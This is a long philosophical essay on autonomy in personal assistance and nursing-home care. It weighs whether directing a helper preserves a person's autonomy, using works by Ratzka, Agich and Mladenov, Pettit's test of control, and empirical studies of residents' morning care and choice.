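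Defenders of directed help can reply that a helper can take over the physical parts of many of these acts. The assistant lifts the girl onto her father's lap and puts the father's arm around her while he talks to her. The woman dictates her apology and the assistant types it. Her sister has no reason to doubt whose apology it is, though she might if the assistant had also thought of the words. This reply works well for acts whose importance depends on who means them.

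It doesn't work for the cello, because the cellist wants to make the movements herself. Defenders can point out that everyone lacks some abilities. Pugh says that a person who doesn't enjoy music loses no practical autonomy by lacking perfect pitch, and he thinks people can be autonomous only in pursuing goals they believe they can achieve. If the cellist accepts that she will never play again and takes up composing, she is no longer like Tom Pinch. This explains how she can be fully autonomous in her new life. But it would be strange to conclude that the injury didn't reduce her autonomy just because she has since stopped hoping to play.

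So some people do lose something that directed help can't give back, but only for the acts they want to do themselves. These acts vary a great deal from person to person, though hardly anyone would include laundry. One man may feel about cooking Sunday dinner as the cellist feels about playing, while his brother would happily never cook again. Hrdá may have very few such acts.

### Finding out what one wants by doing it

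People often learn what they want by doing things. A woman rearranging her living room pushes the sofa under the window, dislikes it, drags it back, and realises that she wanted to keep the view clear. She could not have told a helper this at the start. Racine and colleagues offer some support for this idea, though they do not discuss helpers. As pragmatists, they hold that knowing the world is inseparable from acting in it, and they treat being informed as the result of seeking information. If the same is true of knowing one's own preferences, a person who only gives instructions may miss some of what she would have learned by acting.

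The obvious reply is that the woman in the example learned from seeing the result and being able to change it, and directed help allows both. She can sit in the room, see the sofa under the window as well as the person pushing it can, and have it moved again.

Two difficulties remain. The first is that a person can learn some things only by handling objects, such as how stiff a dough is or how a tool balances. The second is that it is harder to ask another person to move a sofa for the sixth time than to move it oneself. Someone who worries about her assistant's patience may settle for the fifth position and then, like Harry, persuade herself that she prefers it. A more patient assistant would solve the second difficulty but not the first.

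This argument applies to open-ended activities such as cooking, gardening or decorating. It has little force for taking a pill or going through a door, which rarely teach people what they want. Where it does apply, the person's later decisions are less well informed than they might have been, which is a reason for concern even for someone who thinks only deciding matters.

### Whether someone who never acts can still judge

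A person who directs a helper has to know what to ask for and whether she got it. Pugh argues that acting effectively requires certain true beliefs. In his example, Sheila is thirsty and fills a glass from the kitchen tap, not knowing that the water is contaminated. She has reasoned well, but because of her false belief, what she does no longer serves her aim. Similarly, someone who hasn't cooked for twenty years might ask for a beef stew in half an hour. She might accept that the bathroom is clean because she has forgotten where the dirt collects. If her knowledge of every task faded like this, she would still give instructions, but they would have less and less to do with what she wanted. Unlike the argument about the cello, this one could apply to any task that takes some know-how, including the laundry.

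But people can judge many things they can't do. Most people who can tell a good haircut from a bad one have never cut hair. The blogger thesteveway presumably knows whether his shirt is on straight, although someone else dresses him. A disabled person may also know more than her helper about how a task should go, because she feels when a strap is too tight. Directing is also a kind of practice, since a woman who has taught ten assistants to make her favourite soup has gone through the recipe at least ten times.

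The reply is less convincing when the result does not show how well the helper did the work. An assistant who sorts a week's pills into a box may make a mistake that nobody would notice at a glance. Non-disabled people rely on accountants and electricians in the same way, but someone who needs help with nearly everything has to take other people's word for more. Whether her judgement would decline is a factual question, and experiments on loss of activity and choice have some bearing on it. If it did decline, she could prevent some of the harm by asking how the work was done and occasionally having the pills checked against the prescription.

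## The view that deciding and doing are one shared activity

A helper can check a pillbox against the prescription because someone has already decided what should be in it. Much everyday help doesn't follow this order of deciding first and then acting. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she wants to wear a dress. He opens the wardrobe and says the green one is in the wash. He holds up the blue one and she makes a face. He holds up a skirt and mentions that it's cold out, and she says the skirt will do if he can find her thick tights. While he is pulling the tights on for her, her hip starts to hurt, so she goes out in trousers instead.

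She settled on trousers while he was helping her dress. When he held up the blue dress, he also helped her find out that she didn't want it. She changed her mind because of her hip and his remark about the weather. On the third view, this is what living with help is normally like. Decisions take shape between two people while one is helping the other, so nobody can assess her autonomy in deciding separately from the doing.

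Defenders of directed help could describe the morning as a series of small decisions. She refused the blue dress, accepted the skirt and called a halt when her hip hurt, and each time the assistant did as she wished. That description is fair, but it requires counting making a face as a decision, and it leaves out the assistant's choice of what to hold up.

### Habits and decisions

Many everyday acts don't involve even a small decision, and the philosopher George Agich builds his account of autonomy on this fact. In *Reassessing Autonomy in Long-term Care* (1990), he contrasts "ideal" autonomy with "actual" autonomy. An ideally autonomous person is independent, knows her own desires and interests, and chooses rationally among clear options. Agich traces this picture to seventeenth-century political and legal debates. He thinks it still has a place in law and politics, where it protects people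 from tyranny, but that it describes very little of ordinary life. The ideal picture suggests a path with a decision at each fork. Agich compares actual autonomy to "an open field with no clearly defined alternatives", which people cross mostly by habit.

If a habitual act involves no decision, something else has to make it the person's own. Agich, following the philosopher Frithjof Bergmann, argues that this is identification. An act is free if the person can recognise the wishes, habits and commitments behind it as hers. Depending on something therefore does not make her less free as long as she identifies with it.

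Agich's main example is a woman in a wheelchair who needs help with daily activities. She is devoted to a cause called Food for Peace. Twice a week she stuffs envelopes for the local chapter, its members visit her, and she rejoices when its projects appear on television. She doesn't care whether her bath is at six on Thursday morning or at two on Friday. Agich calls her the "paradigm case" of someone who has actual autonomy but would not count as autonomous on the liberal view. A nursing home could offer her a long list of choices about bingo, outings and hairdressing without adding to her autonomy, because she doesn't care about any of them.

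Bioethics has focused more on large decisions than on everyday ones. In a book review on the blog GeriPal, Alex Smith notes that in a standard textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, 34 of the 41 pages on respect for autonomy are about informed consent. Holstein and co-authors, whose book he is reviewing, hold that most older people in long-term care worry less about major medical decisions than about things like making a private phone call or having somewhere private to see visitors.

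Agich's argument is a problem for any account that divides autonomy into decisions and their execution, because a habit may be neither. A man who has always had his tea before he washes, for example, may never have decided on that order. If a new aide washes him first, she takes something from him even though she has neither overruled a decision nor failed to carry one out.

The independent-living view can account for this case if its defenders give up the idea that control always starts with a decision. On Pettit's account of control, if the aide follows the man's usual order and would change it as soon as he objected, his preferences control what she does, even though he has never stated them. This is a real concession, because it means that Ratzka's "boss" gives only some of the orders and that a good helper has to know the person's habits as well as their instructions.

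One problem with identification is that staff may assume it without checking. The woman in the wheelchair may well not care when she has her bath, but Ratzka cared a great deal about his bedtime, and busy staff would find it convenient to assume that all residents are like her. The obvious way to find out is to ask, and if she answers that any time will do, she has decided to leave the timing to the staff. Another problem is that people may come to identify with whatever they are given. The resident who talked himself into liking an 8 p.m. bedtime would pass Agich's test, although his wishes had no influence on the rule.

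In *Dependence and Autonomy in Old Age* (2003), Agich calls choice "undeniably important, but not all-important" and presents his framework as a complement to the liberal view. He also thinks carers may influence what older people decide, arguing that being open to influence is not the same as being enslaved. That remark would make little sense if nobody could distinguish the older person's decision from the carer's.

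### Whose decision it is

Agich's argument is about how much of life consists of decisions. Writers on relational autonomy, the view that people become and stay self-governing through their relations with others, ask instead whether a decision belongs to one person at all.

Ells (2000), in *Autonomy and chronic impairment*, studied the experience of people with long-term impairments and concluded that they have a "situated-independence", meaning that they are independent through their many connections with their bodies, other people and the world around them. Ells likewise extends the self beyond consciousness to the body, other people and the structures of the world. If the self reaches that far, we cannot simply say that a woman decides and her assistant acts, because he is in some sense already part of the self that decides.

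This view fits how some long partnerships feel to the people in them, but it is hard to apply to a disagreement. When the assistant says the skirt is a mistake, the woman is not arguing with part of herself. Hrdá's insistence that her assistant is a full and unique human being also suggests that he is separate from her. He has his own opinions about what she should do, and sometimes his own reasons for wanting her to do it.

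Reindal, who compared how professionals and disabled people define independence, locates it in the relationship. Altomonte and Bagnall Munson (2021), in *Autonomy on the horizon*, list Reindal's 1999 article among works that define independence as a "two-way responsibility" that emerges in interaction. On this definition, a disabled woman and her assistant both have to maintain her independence, which isn't already complete when she hires him. This might mean that she makes herself understood and he pays attention. The assistant has a larger part here than in Ratzka's list, but the two can share responsibility without having the same responsibility, and saying what she wants is still her part.

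Sherwin and Winsby apply a relational view to frail older people in nursing homes. As *Self-worth systems in aging societies* summarises their work, relationships, institutional routines and differences in power can all enable or hinder a resident's autonomy. This applies to both decisional and executional autonomy, in Collopy's terms. A rota can stop a resident from going to bed when she wants to, and after years of living by it she can stop considering what time she would prefer. An observer therefore can't judge whether a resident decided freely just by watching her say yes.

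These are strong reasons to think that people need others in order to decide well, but weaker reasons to think that the others do part of the deciding. Someone who needed a patient teacher to learn arithmetic still does her sums herself. Similarly, a resident may need an aide who gives her time to think, but the decision she then reaches can still be hers alone. Van Loon and colleagues call the relational side of autonomy crucial for older people with physical impairments, while also saying that these people are generally able to make their own choices.

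### Mladenov on the customer and the boss

A sharp relational reading of personal assistance comes from inside the independent-living movement. In *Personal assistance for disabled people and the understanding of human being*, Mladenov (2012) draws on nearly ten years of activism in Bulgaria. He examines a model policy that Ratzka edited in 2004 for a project with disabled people's organisations from nine European countries. The policy uses thoroughly individualist language, calling the user a "customer or boss" whose purchasing power can make competing providers improve their services.

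Mladenov considers an objection to the whole view that deciding is enough for autonomy. Personal assistance departs from the idea that a person's body must do everything for itself, because it spreads bodily action across a network of helpers. But critics could say that it does so by making the mind even more self-sufficient than before. The result would be a sovereign decision-maker who acts through other people's bodies, which is close to Descartes' division between mind and body.

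Mladenov answers that the details of Ratzka's policy don't fit this picture, because they spread out choice and control as well as physical work. Users can start with little responsibility for their services and gradually learn to take on more. They can bring a person of their choice, ideally another user, to the assessment of their needs and to any appeal. The scheme pays for their training. If people can't select or employ assistants themselves, someone close to them can do it, and the scheme covers the cost. He concludes that the policy presupposes a "distributed, relational" human being, whatever its language suggests, and that independence is a particular kind of interdependence.

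Mladenov is right that nobody is born knowing how to be the kind of boss Ratzka describes. Many disabled people have never had a job, let alone employed anyone, and they learn from others who have done it. But most of the support Mladenov describes helps a person become able to direct her assistants or get the money to pay them. Once she has learned and asks for the window to be open, the people who taught her have no share in that decision. Where a relative chooses the assistants, it's clear that the decision is the relative's. Mladenov shows that the ability to decide is spread over many people, but each decision can still belong to one person.

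Mladenov's Bulgarian evidence depends on this. In 2007 the city of Sofia adopted rules for personal assistance that disabled activists had written themselves. The city amended them twice the following year, the first time without openly saying so. Forty-five disabled people signed a letter of protest to the national ombudsman in 2010. Mladenov uses the story to argue that users must stay organised after they win a law, but it also shows officials replacing the users' decisions with their own.

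### Dependence for the time being

Altomonte and Bagnall Munson studied how staff describe people as autonomous while giving them a great deal of help. Altomonte spent 15 months observing a unit in a New York City nursing facility where patients, mostly over 70, typically spend two to four weeks recovering after a hospital stay. Bagnall Munson spent 18 months at a programme elsewhere in New York State for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, who live in their own apartments with staff support. This programme is very different from personal assistance because its staff never simply do a task for someone. Its care plans say that staff will "train", "support" or "model".

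Both organisations aimed to make people "as independent as possible", and both reconciled this aim with people's current dependence by treating that dependence as a stage in a longer project. At the nursing facility, the project was to return to an earlier life at home. When one woman left with round-the-clock home care, her social worker was delighted, because such care is hard to get and made it possible for her to go home. In the other programme, the project was to keep participants' futures open. Staff praised a new participant, Tyler, for readily asking for help with his budget.

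Staff could also treat doing something alone as the wrong kind of independence. A patient on blood thinners, for whom a fall would be especially dangerous, got up at night to use the bathroom without ringing the bell, and her son and the staff scolded her. She had decided to go and had gone on her own, so in Collopy's terms she had both decisional and executional autonomy, but the staff thought she had misjudged when to be independent.

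This approach offers a way to respect people who can't yet do much, but it works badly for someone whose dependence will last. Altomonte and Bagnall Munson report that nobody at either site spoke of dependence as part of the future. Hrdá's dependence is permanent, and she does not regard it as a stage toward anything else. If she were autonomous only because she might one day need less help, she would not be autonomous at all. The observations also come mainly from the standpoint of staff, so they are good evidence of how staff reconcile the two ideas but much weaker evidence of how much control the patients and participants had.

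The care plans show how it can become unclear who made a decision. Every goal in the disability programme was worded as something the participant "would like to" do. According to one plan, Dana would like to learn independent meal planning, and staff would train her to write a grocery list. The wording would be the same whether Dana proposed this or agreed when someone else suggested it.

### Hard to tell, or nothing to tell

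Dana's plan and the case of the woman who ended up in trousers both support a weak version of the third view, that deciding and doing are often hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers who have observed morning care in detail also describe residents and staff settling things as they go. The strong version is that there is no fact about who decided. The third view needs this version to reject the distinction altogether, because a distinction can be sound even when it is hard to apply.

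None of these writers clearly defends the strong version. Altomonte and Bagnall Munson come closest when they write that autonomy "doesn't exist in any tangible form" and that people construct it through interaction. People also construct marriages and debts through interaction, yet there are still facts about who is married to whom and who owes what.

Plain cases of overruling are harder for the strong version to explain. Suppose Mrs White has decided to keep her newspapers, but her aide decides to throw them out and does so while she is at the grocery store. Their long relationship, the aide's good intentions and everything that shaped Mrs White's attachment to the papers may help explain what happened, but it is still clear who decided.

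The New York study contains real cases of this kind. Brendan, a participant in the disability programme, liked to take long walks alone on a secluded riverside path. His parents and the staff worried about the summer heat and the risk of assault, and his social worker suggested that he join a walking group. He objected that the group didn't go as far as he did. His parents then made it a rule that he could not go past a certain point alone. They also encouraged him to see the walks as a chance to share his interests with friends, but the rule went against the wishes he had made clear.

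Charlotte, who was 26, thought it was up to her when and what she ate. She stopped eating unless someone was with her, and her weight fell to around 80 pounds. Staff set up a system for her to photograph her meals, but it kept failing, and the programme eventually discharged her to a group home. She may have been too ill to make that decision, and the staff may have been right to act. Altomonte and Bagnall Munson write that the group home "would more fully support her autonomous project", but they do not say whether she agreed to the move. If she didn't, this description hides the most important fact about the move, that other people decided it for her.

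Defenders of directed help have a strong reply, which is that they need the distinction between deciding and doing to explain what is wrong when a helper overrules someone who is able to decide. Mrs White was wronged because the decision was hers and the aide acted on a different one. Without the distinction, she could complain only that the relationship had gone badly or that the aide had been unkind. But a relationship can also go badly when two people argue as equals, and the aide might have been kind. Similarly, Ratzka objected to who set his 8 p.m. bedtime, and he could have made the same complaint if the staff had been kind.

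Someone who holds the third view could accept all this and defend a weaker claim, that two people make separate decisions when help breaks down but may make a single decision together when it goes well. Similarly, two people who dance well together may be unable to say which of them decided to turn, even though everyone can tell when one drags the other off the floor. This position is more plausible, but its defenders would now be claiming that some decisions are joint, and no longer that the distinction misdescribes life with help. Treating a decision about a woman's own clothes as joint also raises the question of why her assistant should have an equal say in what she wears, which doesn't arise for the dancers.

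Pettit's test is useful for these mixed cases because one can apply it without finding the moment of decision. The test is what would have happened if she had objected. If the assistant would have put the trousers back and looked for something else, she controlled what she wore, however much he contributed to the idea. But she did not control it if he would have put them on her anyway, even though she was content with them. Whether she can count on him to stop every time is a separate question about domination.

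The test works less well when the helper has influenced what she would object to. An assistant who always holds up the trousers first, because they are the easiest thing to put on, may never have to overrule her. She gets used to them, stops asking for dresses, and would say truthfully that she is wearing what she wants. Asking what would happen if she said no will not reveal the assistant's influence, because she no longer wants to refuse. Only someone who remembered that she used to ask for dresses, or an assistant who sometimes held one up first, would discover it.

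## How much is decided while a task is carried out

The woman asked for help with dressing but didn't say what should come out of the wardrobe first, so an assistant who always holds up the trousers first isn't disobeying her. Almost any task leaves some choices to the person who carries it out, and those choices are that person's discretion. This is the first point on which the three views differ. Someone who hands over a task that involves many choices also hands over some of the deciding. How much she gives up depends on how much those choices matter to her and whether she can keep control of them.

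### A morning wash

Suppose a man's arms are too weak for him to wash or dress himself. His assistant arrives, and he says that he'd like to get up now and wear the blue shirt. Before he is dressed, at least twelve things have to go one way or another:

| How the choice is made | Choices |
|---|---|
| He states it that morning | when to start; which shirt |
| A standing instruction covers it | bathroom or bedroom; how warm the water is; which arm goes into the sleeve first; what to do when his shoulder hurts |
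| The assistant guesses | how fast to go; how hard to scrub his back; whether he wants a jumper |
| Nobody notices it | the order in which she washes him; whether the bathroom door stays open; who brushes his hair |

The counts of two, four, three and three are only illustrative. Someone else could divide the same wash into five choices or thirty, and one painful pull on the shoulder may matter more to him than everything else on the list. Saying that he made half the decisions would therefore mean little. But however finely the wash is divided, some choices will probably fall into each row.

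More detailed instructions would move some choices up the table, but never all of them. The *Sample Training Checklist* from Direct Funding Ontario, in Canada, describes a morning routine in 19 steps, written in the voice of the person being helped. Unplugging the wheelchair and opening the blinds are separate steps, while the whole wash is a single step, "Wash and rinse my body".

The bottom row is the hardest to study, because people can't report choices they didn't notice. *Nursing staff's actions during older residents' transition into long-term care facility* (Eika, Espnes and Hvalvik, 2014) describes two examples from a nursing home in rural Norway. In one, a care worker was about to pull off a resident's T-shirt, turned away to fill the sink, and saw in the mirror that he was taking it off himself. In the other, a colleague was about to hand a resident her hairbrush when a nurse, who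 knew the resident could brush her own hair, "automatically" grabbed the brush and did it for her. The care worker and the nurse were embarrassed or sorry afterwards, which suggests that they would have acted differently if they had noticed they had a choice.

A man who washes himself doesn't decide most details of how he does it. He is guided by what he feels on his skin and by the kind of habits Agich called actual autonomy. When an assistant washes him, she follows her own habits and can't feel the cloth on his back as he does.

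### Four ways of keeping hold of the choices

The man can give detailed instructions. Hand in Hand's *a guide to developing care task lists*, for people who employ carers and attendants, recommends listing each day's tasks with their times, writing separate step-by-step lists for delicate tasks, and testing the lists with friends or family to find what is missing. One member's list for removing a catheter specifies half a basin of warm water and one capful of detergent, and explains how to ease the elastic straps off their buttons without tearing them. This much detail makes sense when a small mistake could do damage or the helper is new. But it takes a lot of work, because the man has to foresee what could go wrong and, if he gives the instructions aloud, keep talking throughout his wash.

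Standing instructions, such as always putting the left arm into the sleeve first, save him from repeating himself. But they can go out of date, and they work only if the helper knows them and treats them as binding. In the Norwegian home, Eika and colleagues found detailed care plans on the residents' bathroom walls. Staff updated them once a year, before the temporary summer workers came, and most of the permanent staff treated them only as guidelines. One nurse saw no point in updating written information because nobody read it. Staff interviewed for *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes* describe a better practice of recording what residents like and checking again over the following weeks, months and years. Rechecking makes the instructions more reliable but takes up some of the time they were supposed to save.

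A standing instruction is also easy to confuse with a rule that someone else made. "Shower on Fridays" is the resident's own decision if she asked for it, and otherwise it is the home's timetable. *Developing a person-centred care environment aiming to enhance the autonomy* (van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023), a study of policy at two Dutch care organisations, observes that schedules, checklists and protocols help organise care but can hinder autonomy when they take priority over the people involved.

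A third way is to have a helper who knows him. After a year, she can tell from his face that the water is too cool, and he hardly needs to say anything. But this knowledge takes time to build up and is lost when she leaves. Familiarity can also make her harder to direct. Porter, Shakespeare and Stöckl (2019), in *Performance management*, interviewed 30 people who employed personal assistants and 28 assistants in Britain. One employer valued friendship because her assistant wanted to help and didn't have to be told. But another found that assistants who had settled in "try to cut corners", and a third said that it felt "awkward" to give close instructions or point out mistakes.

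Finally, he can correct her as she goes, by saying "slower" or "not so hard". This works even for choices that neither of them foresaw, but the correction comes after the mistake has started. That hardly matters with a shirt, but once she has lifted his bad shoulder, he can't undo it. He also has to notice the problem, be able to speak and be willing to make a fuss.

Many people who could speak up while receiving help don't. Simmons, Rahman and colleagues (2011), in *Resident-Directed Long-Term Care*, had observers watch the morning care of 73 residents in two American nursing homes. They recorded 2,766 observations of getting up, toileting, dressing and where to have breakfast. Staff offered a choice in 18% of them and none in 70%, but in 838 of those 1,943 cases without a choice, nobody came to give that kind of help at all during the morning. Without those 838 cases, staff offered a choice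 about three times in ten. When staff offered none, residents objected or asked for something else at most 4% of the time. Yet staff met between 87% and 93% of the requests residents did make.

Simmons and colleagues doubt that the silent residents already had what they wanted, since neither home had a record of their morning preferences and aides did not look after the same people each day. The residents averaged 14.5 out of 30 on a short test of mental functioning, so many of them had serious cognitive impairments, and the figures may not apply to someone like the man in the example. Still, they are a reason not to treat silence as a standing instruction to carry on.

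### When a helper should ask

An assistant who asked about all twelve choices every morning would be exhausting. As a simple rule, she should ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the trouble a wrong guess would cause, is greater than the trouble of asking.

Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1 point. If there is a 30% chance that she is wrong about the jumper, and a mistake would be a loss of 2 points for him, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. That is less than 1, so she should guess. Now suppose she is 90% sure that his shoulder is well enough for her to lift his arm, but a mistake would mean a day of pain, which he counts as a loss of 50 points. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so she should ask, although she is much surer about the shoulder than about the jumper. When a mistake would mean a loss of 50 points, she should ask whenever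 the chance of being wrong is above 2%.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call expected regret, the amount someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. The rule assumes that he will answer clearly and in time for her to act. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes much the same rule for AI agents, whose designers face the same problem.

People seem to follow something like this rule already, though imperfectly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to imagine receiving requests, such as a friend asking for a pot from the cabinet in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and to rate how likely they were to ask which one. Their ratings were about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when there was some uncertainty than when there was none, but more uncertainty did not raise them further. They were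 also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this made less difference. Imagining these requests is very different from washing someone, but if helpers behave similarly, whether they ask will depend more on their own doubts than on how much the other person stands to lose, and an assistant who feels sure about the shoulder may not ask.

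Asking people what they want takes time. Schnelle, Rahman and colleagues (2013), in *A Controlled Trial of an Intervention to Increase Resident Choice*, spent 12 weeks training aides in four American nursing homes to ask questions such as "Do you want to get up now or after breakfast?" Afterward, aides offered a choice about getting up 33% of the time, up from 21%, and about dressing 32% of the time, up from 20%. The average time they spent on each resident's morning care rose by about 100 seconds, from 8.01 to 9.68 minutes. The questions themselves probably took only part of that. Some choices take longer to carry out, since helping someone to the toilet can take 5 to 10 minutes longer than changing her. Aides also left fewer residents without any help getting up or dressing, which added to the time.

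### Who sets the costs

The rule gives the right answer only if the points assigned to each outcome are right, and the assistant is badly placed to judge them. Suppose she and the man agree there is a 20% chance that she is scrubbing his back too hard. She counts this as a minor annoyance worth 2 points, which gives 0.4, so she doesn't ask. He knows it would leave his skin sore all day and would say 20 points, which gives 4, so she should have asked. She made the wrong decision despite applying the rule correctly, and nothing in the rule would reveal her mistake.

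Whoever sets the costs therefore decides which choices the man hears about. If the assistant sets them, she has decided for him what matters in his morning, however carefully she asks about the rest. He should set them, because he has to live with a bad guess and may have reasons she could not know, such as wanting the blue shirt because his sister gave it to him. He should also say how much he minds being asked. A man who hates talking before breakfast might put the cost of a question at 10 points. He would then prefer her to guess even about the shoulder, and he would be delegating that decision to her.

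The resident can't decide alone how much time and effort a task should take, because the aide's time and back are also involved. In the two homes that Simmons and colleagues observed, each aide had about eight residents on the day shift, so a long conversation with one kept others waiting. The aide can fairly say that she has no time to ask, but she should not conclude from this that the resident doesn't care.

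The man and the nurse don't need to calculate when she should ask. He can indicate roughly how much a mistake or an interruption would matter to him by telling her always to ask before she moves his left arm and never to ask about socks. Such a standing instruction can even cover choices she would otherwise not notice. The rule alone can't do that, because a nurse who reaches for the hairbrush automatically doesn't stop to estimate the chance that she is wrong.

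A question also has to leave the person being helped free to answer as he likes. Staff in Swedish homes for disabled people typically offered two options to avoid a refusal, according to *Staff perspectives on independence and collaborative practices in the IRIS intervention*. One worker would ask whether a resident wanted his room cleaned at 10 or at 1, because he might say no if she asked whether he wanted it cleaned at all. Staff had already decided that the room would be cleaned, so the resident chose only the time.

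Asking twice can have a similar effect. For *Managing relational autonomy in interactions* (2019), Dowling, Williams and colleagues filmed people with intellectual disabilities and their assistants in England. When a young woman called Katie was offered two knives for making a salad, she touched one. Her assistant told her to look properly and asked again which she wanted, and Katie then pointed to the smaller knife. The assistant may have been trying to teach her to choose carefully, but repeating the question implied that her first answer was wrong.

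### Seventeen residents, followed one at a time

The 17 residents whom van Loon and colleagues shadowed in two Dutch nursing-home units were mostly in much the same position as the man in the example. Van Loon, who is a nurse, spent about three hours with each of them. She sat out of sight during washing and dressing, went along to meals and activities, and wrote down everything she saw and heard. She then interviewed each resident for about 15 minutes on average, except for the two with aphasia. From her notes, the team identified six ways in which residents maintained their autonomy:

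1. They did what they had decided themselves. One woman put on her jewellery and lipstick with one hand and picked one of her three perfumes.
2. They took an active part in care that others gave. They said when and where they wanted to wash, which products to use and how fast to go. One asked the nurse whether her hair was properly combed at the neck.
3. They transferred matters to people they trusted. One woman's daughter came every day and chose her clothes, and she said that she never had to ask.
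4. They used the spaces they preferred. Some kept their doors open to greet passers-by, and others made even the nurses ring the bell.
5. They chose how to spend their time. One preferred television documentaries to the conversation in the living room.
6. They took part in important decisions, such as those about medical treatment and money. After several discussions with the management, one man was allowed to cook for himself in his apartment.

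The second and third ways include all four means of keeping control over choices. Residents gave instructions, corrected mistakes, and relied on relatives who knew them. Some relatives laid out the next day's clothes on a chair so that the nurse would know what to do, which works as a standing instruction for one morning.

These means could also fail. A volunteer who thought he knew one resident took her to a table with bingo cards, telling her that she had always liked bingo. Asking her would have taken a few seconds. A few minutes later an occupational therapist moved her to a quiz, where she sang loudly and got all the song questions right.

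Asking more questions would not have helped another resident. A nurse woke her on a Friday for a shower, and the resident said that she felt unwell and didn't want one. The nurse replied that it would be too late otherwise, and that she could go back to bed afterwards. The resident asked to be left in bed. When the nurse tried to put a slipper on her, she kicked it away. The nurse put it on anyway, and she kicked it away again.

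The resident had told the nurse several times what she wanted, so the nurse did not have to guess. The nurse was carrying out a different decision, rather than using her discretion about how to carry out the resident's. The schedule probably had a lot to do with this, since the homes offered showers only a few times a week. The resident had tried instruction and then correction, and both failed because the nurse did not act on them.

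Van Loon and colleagues concluded that all six ways worked only when staff, relatives or friends responded to the resident. This is clearest for the second and third, but it applies even to the first. The woman with the lipstick needed someone to leave her mirror within reach and staff not to take over the way the Norwegian nurse did with the hairbrush.

One person made all the study's observations, on a single day for each resident, and missed 7 of the 17 planned activities, two sessions of morning care and one meal. The residents were not typical of Dutch nursing homes. Managers had chosen the units, and both organisations were trying to promote autonomy. Staff may also have behaved better with a nurse watching. The team did not count how often each way succeeded, so the study can't show whether the slipper incident was rare. The study is good evidence of how residents keep or lose control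 of their care, but the American counts, though they cover a different population, give a better idea of how often staff offer a choice.

### What follows for the three views

An assistant could follow every instruction the man gave and still leave him sore, cold and wearing a jumper he didn't want. Those who think deciding is enough must therefore count all four ways of keeping control of choices as part of directing, along with setting how heavily the helper weighs the drawbacks of asking against those of not asking. Their claim that directed help makes his decisions take effect is then true for the top two rows of the table. It is true for the third if he can easily correct the helper's guesses, and doubtful for the last. In practice, how much control he keeps depends partly on whether he has enough hours of help, assistants who stay and the confidence to complain.

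There is a practical argument for the second view. Someone who washes himself already knows what he wants and can ease off before the cloth hurts, but with a helper he has to work for the same control. This doesn't show that doing things oneself matters in its own right, because a helper who always guessed correctly would remove the difference. Doing things oneself can also take a lot of effort, as it did for the proud, exhausted people Ratzka describes, who spent all morning getting dressed.

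The third view is that deciding and doing are a single shared activity. The wash partly supports this, because choices keep arising until the last button is fastened. The view is most convincing when the assistant makes a guess and the person accepts it. If the assistant holds out a jumper and the man nods, it may not matter which of them decided. But most of the twelve choices were easy to sort by who made them, and the resident who kicked away the slipper could tell her decision from the nurse's.

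## Whether people lose something when others act for them

Suppose the man's assistant became so good at washing him that she always guessed right. He would no longer end up sore or cold, but he might still be worse off than if he had washed himself. His arms might weaken from less use, which would be a loss of ability. He might start to feel that his mornings just happen to him, which would be a loss of felt control. Or he might have less autonomy, regardless of how strong his arms were or how he felt.

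Any of these losses can occur without the others. A woman recovering from a stroke who lets an assistant button her clothes may lose some dexterity and still feel that she runs her own life. A resident of Ratzka's institution who persuaded himself to like the 8 p.m. bedtime would feel in control of it, although he wasn't. Most studies measure felt control, and very few distinguish having someone else act from having someone else decide.

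### Relying on others willingly

Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, combined 30 reports on 2,668 nursing-home residents, pooling the statistics from some reports and sorting residents' remarks from the others into themes. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to have better mental and physical health and to be more willing to rely on staff. The correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Residents who felt controlled by others tended to do worse, but this link was weaker, at −0.16, and did not extend to physical health.

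A correlation of 0.33 is fairly large for research of this kind, but it leaves many exceptions. If felt autonomy and well-being both follow a bell curve, about 61 of every 100 residents in the top half for felt autonomy would also be in the top half for well-being, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

In these studies, autonomy is a feeling of acting willingly and having real choices. The measures do not record who performs a task, so a resident who washes herself and one who tells an aide how to wash her could get the same score. Some questionnaires also cover feeling capable and close to other people. A resident who felt useless because staff did everything for her might therefore score low even if she made all her own decisions.

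Correlations can't show what causes what, either. A depressed resident may feel less free because she is depressed. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials, which were too different to combine. In both, researchers tried to give residents experiences of autonomy. One intervention reduced residents' anxiety, and the other increased their physical activity.

Bradshaw and colleagues use the term "autonomous reliance" for depending on other people willingly. In the five studies that measured it, residents who felt more autonomous were also more willing to rely on staff, with a correlation of 0.39. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that help and autonomy always compete, although it concerns how willingly residents accepted help, not how much they received.

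The residents made the same point. One told an interviewer, "Of course I am dependent. And that is a feeling of safety." Some did not mind having others prepare and serve their food, because they had chosen to give up doing it themselves. Another said she could no longer have managed alone and hadn't wanted to. But residents also said that how they felt about needing help depended on the nurses, including their manner and the look on their faces.

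Other residents wanted to do particular things themselves, such as "make my bed myself" or "arrange my closet". Bradshaw and colleagues classify these remarks under involvement in decisions. But an aide who made the bed exactly as instructed would not be giving the first resident what she asked for, because she, like the cellist who wants to play, wants to do the activity herself.

*Perceptions of self-determination and quality of life among Swedish home care recipients* (Bölenius, Lämås and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people closer to those this dispute is about, who can decide but need help. The 134 participants had an average age of 83, and staff or relatives had judged all of them able to give reliable answers. Participants rated statements such as that they had good chances to decide to get washed and dressed the way they wanted. 70% totally agreed with all five statements about self-care.

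Of the 76 people who answered the questions about personal care, 63 (83%) needed at least some help with it. If the 58 who did not answer were similar, at least 53% of all participants both needed help with personal care and felt fully in charge of it. This is good evidence that people can still feel in control of washing and dressing when they can no longer do them alone.

The study by Bölenius and colleagues is weaker evidence that needing help makes no difference to self-determination. It found about the same share of dependent people among those with high and low self-determination, but only 13 participants said they were independent in personal care, too few for a useful comparison. Bölenius and colleagues also cite a 2015 Swedish study by Hammar and colleagues, in which people who needed help with both personal care and household tasks reported less self-determination than people who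 needed none.

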